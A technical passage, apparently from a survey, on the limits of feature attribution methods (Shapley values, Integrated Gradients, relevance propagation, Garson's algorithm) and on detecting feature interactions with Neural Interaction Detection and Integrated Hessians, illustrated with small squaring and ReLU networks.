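Dividing interactions among features can also make a single feature's score misleading. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, describe the Shapley value as a feature's main effect plus half of each of its pairwise interactions, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on. These parts can have opposite signs and cancel. Suppose the function is x₁ − 2x₁x₂ and both features go from 0 to 1. The main effect of x₁ is 1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so its score is zero, even though setting x₁ back to zero would raise the output from −1 to 0. Integrated Gradients also gives x₁ a score of zero, because the slope with respect to x₁, 1 − 2x₂, averages to zero along the straight line between the two points.

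The opposite error occurs when one feature acts as a switch. For example, the function x₃x₁ + (1 − x₃)x₂ equals x₁ when x₃ is 1 and x₂ when x₃ is 0. At the input (1, 1, 1), changing x₂ alone has no effect on the output. Yet with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give x₁ and x₂ a score of ½ each and the switch x₃ a score of zero. x₂ gets a score because both methods measure effects on the way from the baseline to the input, and x₂ affects the output there whenever x₃ is below 1.

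In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2025) make the related criticism that local Shapley values and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, can assign importance to locally irrelevant features, even when the computation is exact and the features are independent. They propose dividing the inputs into regions where similar features matter and measuring importance separately within each. In the switch example, one region would contain the inputs with x₃ = 1 and the other those with x₃ = 0. This would remove the credit given to x₂ at (1, 1, 1), but the user would still need to see the boundary between the regions to learn what x₃ does.

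### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves a more general negative result. The result concerns questions about how a model behaves near an input, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output, and it holds even for functions with no interactions.

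They treat the use of attribution scores as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone whose loan application failed wants to know whether slightly higher savings would raise or lower the model's score. Take "lower" as the null hypothesis and "raise" as the alternative. A test is any rule, possibly randomized, that uses the attribution scores to pick one of the two. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability that it picks "raise" across all models for which "raise" is correct, and its specificity is the lowest probability that it picks "lower" across all models for which "lower" is correct. A person who ignores the scores and picks "raise" with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which always add up to 1.

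The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. The linearity it needs is weaker than the general kind: in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score must depend only on its own function. Two further assumptions concern the baseline and the models:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour in the neighbourhood doesn't determine its outputs farther away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

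Under these assumptions, no test based on the scores can have a sensitivity and specificity that add up to more than 1, so in the worst case such a test does no better than guessing without the scores.

One feature is enough to see why. Each of these functions of z goes from 0 at the baseline z = 0 to 1 at the input z = 1:

| Function | Score of z | Slope at z = 1 | Output at z = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
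| z | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 3 ReLU(z) − 4 ReLU(z − 0.5) | 1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 2 ReLU(z) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Completeness requires the score to be 1 in every case. A positive score therefore doesn't indicate whether a small increase in z would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

The same construction works with many features. For each feature, the function can have any behaviour near the input and still produce the desired score if it is bent suitably between there and the baseline. Models for which "raise" is correct can therefore have the same scores as models for which "lower" is correct. A test based on these scores must return "raise" with the same probability q for both, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity at most 1 − q. Bilodeau and colleagues use sums of one-feature functions as counterexamples, so their proof involves neither interactions nor entangled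 units.

The test fails only when flexible models are combined with a distant baseline. If the only possible models were straight lines, a score of 1 over a distance of 1 would imply a slope of 1, and the test would always be right. If the baseline lay within the neighbourhood, the score would measure a change the user cared about.

For smooth functions, the reliability of the scores depends on how sharply the function bends. Taimeskhanov and Garreau study such functions for features between 0 and 1. They consider methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the zero rule for unused features, and whose scores change only slightly when the function changes slightly. They show that these methods give each feature a score of roughly the function's slope in that feature times the feature's distance from the baseline. The error in this approximation is at most proportional to the function's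 maximum curvature, so it is zero for a linear function. ReLU networks bend abruptly at the boundaries between their linear pieces. Smoothing those corners makes the curvature finite, but it grows without limit as the smoothing becomes finer, so the bound gives little assurance about an unsmoothed network.

### How often the failure occurs, and what to do instead

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how common the failure is, but a simple random model gives some idea. Suppose a function of one feature goes from the baseline to the input in two equal steps, with slopes drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The sign of the score depends on the sum of the two slopes, while the function's direction near the input depends only on the second. They disagree when the slopes have opposite signs and the first is steeper, which happens a quarter of the time. With ten steps,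 they disagree about 40% of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attribution methods could tell which way a feature would move a trained network's output (for recourse, such as advice to a rejected applicant) and whether the network relied on a feature at all. They plotted the results as ROC curves, which show the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms as the threshold for turning a score into a decision varies. The curves for Integrated Gradients and SHAP often lay close to the diagonal line that random guessing produces. So the failure occurs in trained networks as well as in functions constructed for a proof.

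They propose defining the question precisely and then answering it by evaluating the model directly. To find out whether higher savings raise an applicant's score, we can evaluate the model at many points near the applicant's data and compare the outputs. Many evaluations take little compute for a small network, but they can take a lot for a large model, and they can be expensive if there is a fee for each query.

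A few evaluations can answer some questions about interactions. With x₃ and x₄ fixed at 1, the two-feature test on x₁ and x₂ uses four outputs. It gives 1 for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and 0 for the other two functions with the same scores. Ruling out an interaction at every input takes more evaluations.

This theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For the three functions of z, it gives the correct slopes of 1, −1 and 0. But it describes a function only in an extremely small neighbourhood of a point. Günther and colleagues consider functions that stay close to a straight line but may have tiny, steep wiggles. The gradient at a point can then depend entirely on a wiggle and be unrelated to the effect of a change large enough to matter to the user.

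### Later results on the limits of attribution

Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They take every function in some class that agrees with a model's prediction at one input, and keep only those with the same explanation as the model there. They call the explanation informative if the functions they keep form a less complex set than the original, as measured by its capacity to fit random labels. Gradients are not informative for the class of all differentiable functions, and SHAP values are not informative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

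SHAP fails this test even for additive models made from such trees, where its scores recover each feature's contribution exactly. The scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can confine those points to very small regions and have arbitrary outputs everywhere else. So scores that are correct for one prediction can give almost no information about others.

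The results are better for simpler models. SHAP values are informative for trees of limited depth, given enough sample points in the complexity measure, and gradients are informative for functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a limited rate. The gradient becomes informative for all functions with bounded slopes if the developer supplies, along with the gradient, a guarantee that it changes slowly within a stated distance of the input.

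How much this matters for a trained network depends on which class of functions is appropriate to consider. The class of all differentiable functions includes many that ordinary training would never produce, and a user who knows that a particular network is smooth can consider a smaller class. But the user can't learn from the scores that the network is smooth.

Two further problems involve the data and can occur without interactions. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reviews evidence that gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give weight to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model remove noise from another feature. For example, if x₁ is a signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise, the model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The model uses x₂, so it is correct to give x₂ weight when describing the model. The scores mislead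 only readers who take them to mean that x₂ is associated with the outcome.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns collinear features, which carry nearly the same information. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal, the models 2x₁ and 2x₂ predict almost equally well but rank the two features in opposite orders. The paper proves that no single ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete, and includes a computer-checked version of the proof. Like the suppressor example, this problem can arise in a linear model, which has no interactions or hidden units.

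### One function, one set of scores

None of these failures depends on how a network's hidden units are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must also have the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the condition as a requirement that attributions depend only on the mathematical function, not the architecture. Integrated Gradients and the input gradient satisfy it because they use only slopes of the whole function, and Shapley values do because they use only the function's outputs.

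The separated and mixed squaring networks for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ have the same gradients, even though software computes them by passing slopes backwards through different hidden units. At (1, 1, 1, 1), the separated network's unit ¼(x₁ + x₂)² contributes ¼ · 2 · 2 = 1 to the slope in x₁, and its other units contribute nothing. In the mixed network, the single unit ⅛(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² carries the slopes for all four features. It contributes ⅛ · 2 · 4 = 1 to the slope in x₁, and the other units again contribute nothing. At other inputs, several mixed units may contribute to the slope in x₁, but their sum is always x₂. Integrated Gradients averages these same slopes, so it also gives identical scores for both networks.

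ReLU networks have a minor exception at the exact points where units switch on or off. For example, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) equals z, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0 computes a slope of 0 at z = 0. Inputs rarely fall exactly on such a boundary, and a single point on the integration path does not affect Integrated Gradients.

The condition applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function. Two trained networks can have similar accuracy, or even similar outputs, and still have different slopes. *Signal or noise?* (2026) compares attribution maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. It was 0.57 for recognizing a normal heart rhythm, a comparatively simple task. The paper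 suggests that training reached different but equally valid internal representations. But if an attribution method satisfies implementation invariance, different internal representations can't change its maps by themselves, so the networks must also have computed different functions.

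## What goes wrong when an output is traced back through shared hidden units?

Some attribution methods pass credit from the output back through the hidden units, layer by layer, to the features. Their scores can depend on how a network computes its function, so implementation invariance doesn't hold for every attribution method. Even when the features get the same scores in two networks, the credit may reach them by different routes. Those routes could show which features acted together, which the scores alone can't do.

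### Products of absolute weights

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, ranks features using only the weights. Take a network with one hidden layer, and write wⱼᵢ for the weight from feature i to unit j and vⱼ for the weight from unit j to the output. The importance of feature i is

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wⱼᵢ| / Σₖ |wⱼₖ|

and dividing each Gᵢ by their total gives percentages. Each hidden unit has an amount of credit equal to the size of its output weight, and splits it among the features in proportion to the sizes of their weights. Tsang and colleagues, in their work on detecting interactions from weights, describe the method more simply as multiplying the weight matrices together after making every entry positive. Researchers still apply it to small networks, for example in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* and *Modeling the relationship between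 residents’ happiness and human settlement quality*.

For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, Garson's algorithm assigns each feature 25% of the importance in both the separated and the mixed squaring networks. These equal shares are reasonable because the four features have equal roles, but they contain no information about which features are multiplied together.

We could look for interacting pairs by multiplying two features' weights within each unit. With squaring units, the coefficient of xᵢxₖ in the output is exactly 2 Σⱼ vⱼwⱼᵢwⱼₖ. In the mixed network, the four unwanted pairs have a coefficient of zero only because their terms cancel. If we use absolute weights, no terms can cancel, and all six pairs get a coefficient of 1. Absolute weights still give the right answer in the separated network.

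Hidden cancellation can distort the ranking of single features too. Consider

ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 2) − ReLU(x₃ + 2)

with both features between −1 and 1. Both units are always on, so the output is simply x₁. Garson's algorithm nevertheless gives x₃ 75% of the importance and x₁ only 25%. Tsang and colleagues prove that a product of absolute weights is an upper bound on how steeply the output can respond. For x₃ the bound is 2, while the true slope is 0.

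An alternative keeps the signs, adding up vⱼwⱼᵢ over the hidden units. According to the CRAN page for NeuralNetTools, an R package that includes both methods, absolute values can mislead where signed weights would cancel. In the example above, the signed sum is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₃, as it should be. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) tested the methods on simulated data with known feature importance. The signed method's rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the others. Garson's algorithm did worst, although it was the most commonly used method in ecology.

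The signed sum makes sense only for units whose output rises with their input. If a unit squares its input, negating all its feature weights leaves its output unchanged but flips the sign of its contribution to the sum.

### Relevance propagation and the four-unit network

Layer-wise relevance propagation explains one output at a time, so it uses the values of the units as well as the weights. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output equal to f(x) and require the total to stay the same from layer to layer. Their proportional rule gives unit or feature i the relevance

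Rᵢ = Σₖ Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where k runs over the units in the layer above, aᵢ is the value of i, and wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k. Each unit thus divides its relevance among its inputs according to how much each one added to its weighted sum. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conserving the total doesn't determine a unique answer, and other versions of the method use different rules.

At the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the output of x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ is 2, and the proportional rule works out as follows:

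| Network | Units above zero | Contribution to the output | Relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | (x₁ + x₂)² = 4 | 1 | 1/2 each to x₁ and x₂ |
| Separated | (x₃ + x₄)² = 4 | 1 | 1/2 each to x₃ and x₄ |
| Mixed | a = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)² = 16 | 2 | 1/2 to each feature |

Both networks give every feature a final score of ½. In the separated network, the relevance travels along two paths, and tracing them back recovers the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Tracing doesn't recover the pairs in the mixed network, because the whole output passes through unit a, which depends on all four features in the same way.

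A cleverer rule for splitting unit a's credit wouldn't help. Recall that the mixed network computes ⅛(a + b − c − d). The same four units with different signs compute the other two pairings:

- x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ = ⅛(a − b + c − d)
- x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ = ⅛(a − b − c + d)

At (1, 1, 1, 1), units b, c and d are all zero, so the output of 2 comes from unit a in all three networks. Unit a has the same value, incoming weights and output weight in each. Any rule that splits a's credit using only those quantities must therefore give the same answer for three different pairings, so it can't be right for all of them.

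The information about the pairs is in the signs of b, c and d, which receive no credit because their values are zero. That doesn't mean they are idle. Write s for x₁ + x₂ and t for x₃ + x₄, both equal to 2 here. Then

- a/8 = (s² + t²)/8 + st/4 = 1 + 1
- b/8 = (s² + t²)/8 − st/4 = 1 − 1

The st terms multiply features from different pairs, and b removes the ones that a introduces. The total for b is zero because this correction cancels a contribution of the same size that the function needs.

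### When the scores differ as well

The plain proportional rule gives the two networks equal scores at every input. A squaring unit with weighted sum u contributes vu² to the output, and the rule passes vu² · (wᵢxᵢ/u) = vuwᵢxᵢ of this to feature i. That is half of xᵢ times the unit's contribution to ∂f/∂xᵢ. Summing over all units gives a score of half of xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, which depends only on the function. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that the rule likewise reduces to the gradient times the input for ReLU networks without biases.

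Many users prefer other rules because the plain one produces noisy pictures. A common choice, the z⁺ rule, passes relevance only along positive contributions. Applied to the squaring networks at (1, 1, 1, 0), where the output is 1, it gives:

| Rule | Network | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Either | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| z⁺ | Separated | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
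| z⁺ | Mixed | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |

When x₄ is zero, changing x₃ does not affect the output, yet the z⁺ rule gives x₃ a positive score in both networks. In the separated network, the contributions of the units (x₃ + x₄)² and (x₃ − x₄)² cancel, but the rule counts only the positive contribution. The error is larger in the mixed network because unit a receives 90% of the relevance and splits it equally among x₁, x₂ and x₃.

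Multiplication can cause a similar problem without shared units of this kind. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule that divides the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. For x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), computing (x₁x₂)x₃ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while computing x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one feature to zero lowers the output by 24 in both cases. The paper reports the same dependence on the order of multiplication in small attention networks that classified handwritten digits.

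### Paths that other features open and close

ReLU units complicate any account based on paths, since a unit that is off passes nothing on. Without biases, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, write a network's output as a product of matrices. In the notation used here, with two hidden layers and output weights v, it is

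f(x) = vᵀM₂W₂M₁W₁x

where each M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. For a given x the expression looks linear, and one can list the paths from x₁ to the output. But the entries of M₁ and M₂ depend on all the features that reach those units.

In a separated network, x₂ is the only other input that can switch the paths from x₁ on or off. In a network with shared units, x₃ and x₄ can switch them too, even if they don't affect what x₁ does to the output. For example, suppose a layer has units ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), where z = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and let x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 and x₃ = 1. If x₄ is 0, z is 0.25 and the credit for x₁ passes through the first unit. If x₄ is −1, z is −0.75 and the credit passes through the second. The slope in x₁ is 0.5 in both cases. Comparing the paths would suggest that x₄ changed the role of x₁, but it only changed which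 unit was active.

### Tests with randomized weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps for images depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels.

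Gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the signs of the scores changed almost at once.

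Sixt and colleagues found that several versions of relevance propagation also failed, and explained why. The z⁺ rule multiplies the relevances at each layer by a matrix with no negative entries. Under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches rank 1, so it turns every starting list of relevances into a multiple of the same list. The map then no longer depends on which output it is supposed to explain. On VGG-16, an image classifier, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

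Two units per layer are enough to show the effect. Suppose each unit passes 70% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 30% to the other. Relevance that starts entirely on one unit is split 70–30 after one layer and about 50.5–49.5 after five. Starting on the other unit gives about 49.5–50.5 after five layers, so by then the split barely depends on where the relevance started.

The failure is linked to mixing because the theorem excludes matrices with columns that are orthogonal to each other, and separate subnetworks produce such columns. In a separated network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, the z⁺ rule could lose the distinctions within each pair, but relevance assigned to the first subnetwork could never reach x₃ or x₄. The plain proportional rule and DeepLIFT, a method based on differences from a reference input, avoid the collapse because both let positive and negative contributions offset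 one another.

### What later work made of the tests

Some of the 2018 results depended on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed the check on those images. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised the more basic objection that the usual similarity measure rewards noise, because two unrelated noisy maps look very different. Randomizing the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a good map should leave it out both before and after randomization. When they blurred parts of each image to see which mattered, Guided Backpropagation and relevance propagation predicted the effects better than gradients or Integrated Gradients.

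The two kinds of test measure different things. A map can highlight the pixels that matter to a classifier without showing why it chose one class over another. In a photograph of a single object, finding the object is most of the task, and Sixt and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the insensitivity to class went unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues add that in a wide network with random weights and one hidden layer, rules that filter out negative terms approximately reproduce the input. A map that reproduces the input will look sensible whatever the network computes.

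Both findings have held up in recent work. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested attribution methods on models of gene activity by masking the genes that each method ranked, and relevance propagation did best on every model. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) describes SplitLRP, a variant of relevance propagation that handles positive and negative parts separately. Replacing the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 with random ones changed SplitLRP's maps little by two of three similarity measures, which stayed near 1.

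*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) represents gradients and a family of relevance rules as probability distributions over paths from the output to the input, and compares these distributions instead of the attribution maps. The distributions differed between trained and randomized networks even when the maps looked alike. They could also be used to distinguish the separated squaring network from the mixed one at (1, 1, 1, 1), but not the three mixed networks from one another, since all three send everything through unit a.

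### Decomposing the contributions of hidden units

*DUNE* (2026) splits shared units in image models. It finds inputs that strongly activate a unit and groups the units in the layer below that drive it. It then divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits that together reproduce the original activation exactly. This works well for a unit that responds to different things on different occasions. It is less suited to unit a, where dividing the weights between x₁ + x₂ and x₃ + x₄ leaves a product, 2(x₁ + x₂)(x₃ + x₄), that belongs to neither part. At (1, 1, 1, 1), that product contributes 8 of the unit's total activation of 16.

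In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) look for groups of units that act together across many inputs. Their method, CODEC, uses each unit's contribution to the output rather than its activity, because a highly active unit may have no effect on the output or may lower it.

CODEC first needs a single number to explain, usually the score of the class that the network ranks highest. It then extends Integrated Gradients to the hidden units. The part of the output that passes from feature i through unit j is

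Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. Adding over the features gives the contribution of unit j, while adding over the units gives the ordinary Integrated Gradients score of feature i. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a few patterns at a time, then finds recurring combinations of contributions, called modes. Finally, CODEC traces the units in a mode back to the pixels that drove them.

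Melander and colleagues applied this to 50,000 images and ResNet-50, an image classifier whose units are grouped into channels. Contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and in the intermediate layers, modes based on contributions matched image classes more closely than modes based on activations. For "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most relevant modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, contribution modes identified the channels to remove more reliably than activation modes. These results are better evidence than a plausible heat map because they show how removing the channels changes the classifier's accuracy.

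The CODEC study also applied the method to a model of the retina, where different combinations of modes changed which visual pattern a cell responded to. In ViT-B, an image model built from attention layers, targeting removals by contributions again worked better than targeting them by activations, but the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50. For language models, the study measured only computing time and left the search for modes to future work. Attribution graphs, which trace credit between learned features inside language models, are a separate method.

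A mode is a group of hidden units and need not correspond to an interaction between features. In the mixed squaring network, the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) use different products, but with a zero baseline, a and b each contribute ½ for both inputs, and c and d contribute nothing. A decomposition of those contributions would therefore put both products in the same mode. In the separated network, the two inputs use different units. The published analysis also builds modes from positive contributions only, which would leave out c and d because they can only lower the output.

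## Can interactions be recovered from an ordinary trained network?

Tracing credit through the mixed squaring network doesn't show which features act together, even though its function contains exactly two interactions. Researchers look for interactions in a trained network either by reading its weights or by changing its inputs and comparing the outputs. Reading the weights is fast, but the result depends on how training arranged the hidden units. Comparing outputs avoids this dependence but can require an enormous number of comparisons.

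### Neural Interaction Detection

Tsang and colleagues developed Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which uses a trained network's weights to detect interactions. It is based on their result that interacting features must share a hidden unit. NID scores possible interactions at each unit in the first hidden layer, using a single number per unit to summarize all the layers above.

The first step is to train a ReLU network with an L1 penalty. In a network with k hidden layers and output weights v, first-layer unit j then gets an aggregated outgoing weight

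zⱼ = entry j of |v|ᵀ · |Wₖ| · … · |W₂|

where the bars make every entry positive. This is the multiplication behind Garson's algorithm, stopped at a hidden unit instead of a feature. The strength of a set of features I at unit j is

ωⱼ(I) = zⱼ · (the smallest |wⱼᵢ| for i in I)

and NID adds these strengths over the units. The smallest weight is a sensible choice because a unit can't make two features interact if one of them has zero weight. Tsang and colleagues also compared six kinds of average, from the maximum to the minimum, and the minimum ranked the most true interactions ahead of the first false one.

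NID computes the strength of every pair of features. For larger sets, it takes a greedy shortcut. At each unit, it sorts the features by the size of their weights and considers only the top two, the top three, and so on. For example, a unit with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 on x₁ to x₄ gives the candidates {1, 2} with strength 0.8zⱼ, {1, 2, 3} with strength 0.1zⱼ, and the full set with strength 0. With 100 features and 140 first-layer units, there are at most 13,860 candidates, out of about 10³⁰ possible sets.

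The last step is to choose how many of the top-ranked interactions to keep. Tsang and colleagues fit a GAM with one small network for each feature and one for each of the top K interactions, and raise K until the validation error stops falling. In their experiments, they stopped once the GAM matched the full network. This took 12 interactions for hourly bicycle rentals, with an average of 4.7 features each. For recognizing letters from 16 features, it took one interaction of all 16, which reveals nothing about the structure because a function of all the features is as unrestricted as the original network.

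### Results on ten synthetic functions

Tsang and colleagues tested NID on ten functions, F₁ to F₁₀, each with ten features and 30,000 samples. They used a plain network and a second version that also had a small separate network for each feature, whose outputs were added to the main network's output. They measured performance by AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair ranks above a randomly chosen non-interacting one, so random ranking would score 0.5. Additive Groves, the main competing method, compares ensembles of trees with and without a given interaction.

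| Method | Average | F₂ | F₄ | F₅ | F₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NID, plain network | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| NID, with one-feature networks | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Additive Groves | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Three older statistical methods averaged between 0.70 and 0.76. NID also ran orders of magnitude faster than Additive Groves, but its lead in accuracy came from F₅ and F₆. On the other eight functions, NID with one-feature networks and Additive Groves both averaged 0.93.

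The one-feature networks help on F₂ and F₄ because those functions contain main effects, such as x₉ and 1/(1 + x₁₀²) in F₄. A plain network computes these terms in the same first-layer units as everything else, so x₉ can share units with features it doesn't interact with, and NID then reports false pairs. If a separate network handles x₉, the L1 penalty can shrink the weights on x₉ in the main network. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the plain network scored 0.999 on F₃, which has the same two main effects and differs from F₄ only in lacking the term (x₁x₄)².

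On F₆, the one-feature networks do harm. The function includes √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), an interaction of three features. When at least one of them is near −1 or 1, this is close to

c + ½x₈² + ½x₉² + ½x₁₀²

which is a sum of main effects. Tsang and colleagues plotted the trained one-feature networks and found these parabolas. The main network then had little reason to use x₉ or x₁₀, which appear nowhere else in F₆. F₆ has eight true pairs, three of them within this triple. If the other five ranked perfectly, an AUC of 0.70 means that the three outranked only about a fifth of the false pairs.

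The greedy shortcut always proposes nested sets at a unit, so it can miss interactions that are not nested. In a test with 200 features and mostly non-nested interactions of two to five features, NID found only 19% to 30% of the true interactions at each order. A competing method that assumes multiplicative interactions found at least 96%.

### Where weight reading breaks down

NID uses absolute weights, so it has the same problem as Garson's algorithm on the mixed squaring network for x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. In the separated network, NID gives {1, 2} and {3, 4} a strength of ½ each and the other four pairs zero. In the mixed network, it gives all six pairs a strength of 4 · ⅛ · 1 = ½, although only two of them interact. The set of all four features also gets ½. Replacing each square with many ReLU units doesn't help, because each ReLU unit still has weights of equal size on the four features.

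Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, make the general objection that NID lacks implementation invariance, because two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski (2019), in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*, add that NID does not necessarily detect interactions better in a network that predicts better, because errors in the model are intertwined with errors in extracting interactions from it.

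NID's good results on the synthetic functions suggest that training seldom produces first layers as thoroughly mixed as this one. The regularized networks trained on x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ fit this pattern, since their first layers kept the two interactions mostly separate. But when interactions share features, the first layer can mix them despite an L1 penalty, and NID cannot detect the cancellation.

### Testing the function

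The two-feature test and, for smooth functions, the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ depend only on the function the network computes. In the mixed network, each of the four units contributes ¼ to the derivative for x₁ and x₂, so it equals 1. For x₁ and x₃, units a and d contribute ¼ each and units b and c contribute −¼ each, so the derivative is exactly zero and correctly shows no interaction despite the entanglement. NID fails on the same network because it discards the signs that make these contributions cancel.

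In a trained network the cancellation is only approximate. But the networks trained on this function predicted so accurately that a test over a wide range of inputs would easily distinguish a stray x₁x₃ term from a true product. A derivative at one point is less reliable, because a bump too small to affect the predictions can still curve sharply.

Cui and colleagues therefore average the second derivative over the data. Averaging its absolute value makes small errors add up and produce false interactions. If we average first and then take the absolute value, errors tend to cancel, but so do some real interactions. For example, the second derivative of x₁²x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₂ is 2x₁, which averages to zero when x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1. They compromise by dividing the data into clusters, taking the absolute value of the average within each, and combining the results. Two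 clusters, one for negative and one for positive x₁, would be enough to find the interaction in x₁²x₂. They also train a Bayesian network, which has a probability distribution over its weights, so they can estimate the uncertainty of each interaction.

They prove, under smoothness conditions, that the error in these averages is at most proportional to the network's prediction error. For example, if two features are spread evenly over a rectangle, the average second derivative equals the two-feature test at the rectangle's corners, divided by the rectangle's area. If every prediction is within ε of the truth, the average can be off by at most 4ε divided by the area. Using smaller clusters captures more varied interactions but weakens the guarantee, because the area is smaller. NID has no comparable guarantee.

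### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues extend Integrated Gradients to pairs by applying it to its own scores, which measures how much feature j contributed to the score φᵢ of feature i. For two different features this gives

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives.

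Most of the scores' properties come from Integrated Gradients. All the Γᵢⱼ, including the self-terms Γᵢᵢ, add up to f(x) − f(x′), and those in row i add up to φᵢ. The scores are linear in the model, Γᵢⱼ equals Γⱼᵢ, and two smooth networks that compute the same function have the same scores. If only two features differ from the baseline, their self-terms and the interaction between them account for the whole change in the output.

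For x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, Γ₁₂ is ¼ and Γ₁₃ is 0. For x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ these values are swapped, so Integrated Hessians distinguishes two functions that have identical single-feature scores. Janizek and colleagues interpret the self-term Γᵢᵢ as feature i's main effect, but half of each product's effect goes to the self-terms. Γ₁₁ is therefore also ¼, even though raising x₁ alone from the baseline doesn't change either function's output.

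To get around the zero second derivatives of ReLU networks, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network, without retraining, with the smooth function

SoftPlus(z) = (1/c) · log(1 + e^(cz))

which approaches ReLU as c grows. A smaller c makes the integral easier to compute, but changes the function more. Some cancellations survive the replacement exactly: SoftPlus(z) − SoftPlus(−z) equals z, just as it does for ReLU. Implementation invariance does not fully survive. ReLU(z) and ½ReLU(2z) are the same function, but their smoothed versions differ slightly, so two identical ReLU networks can have different Integrated Hessians. The difference vanishes as c grows.

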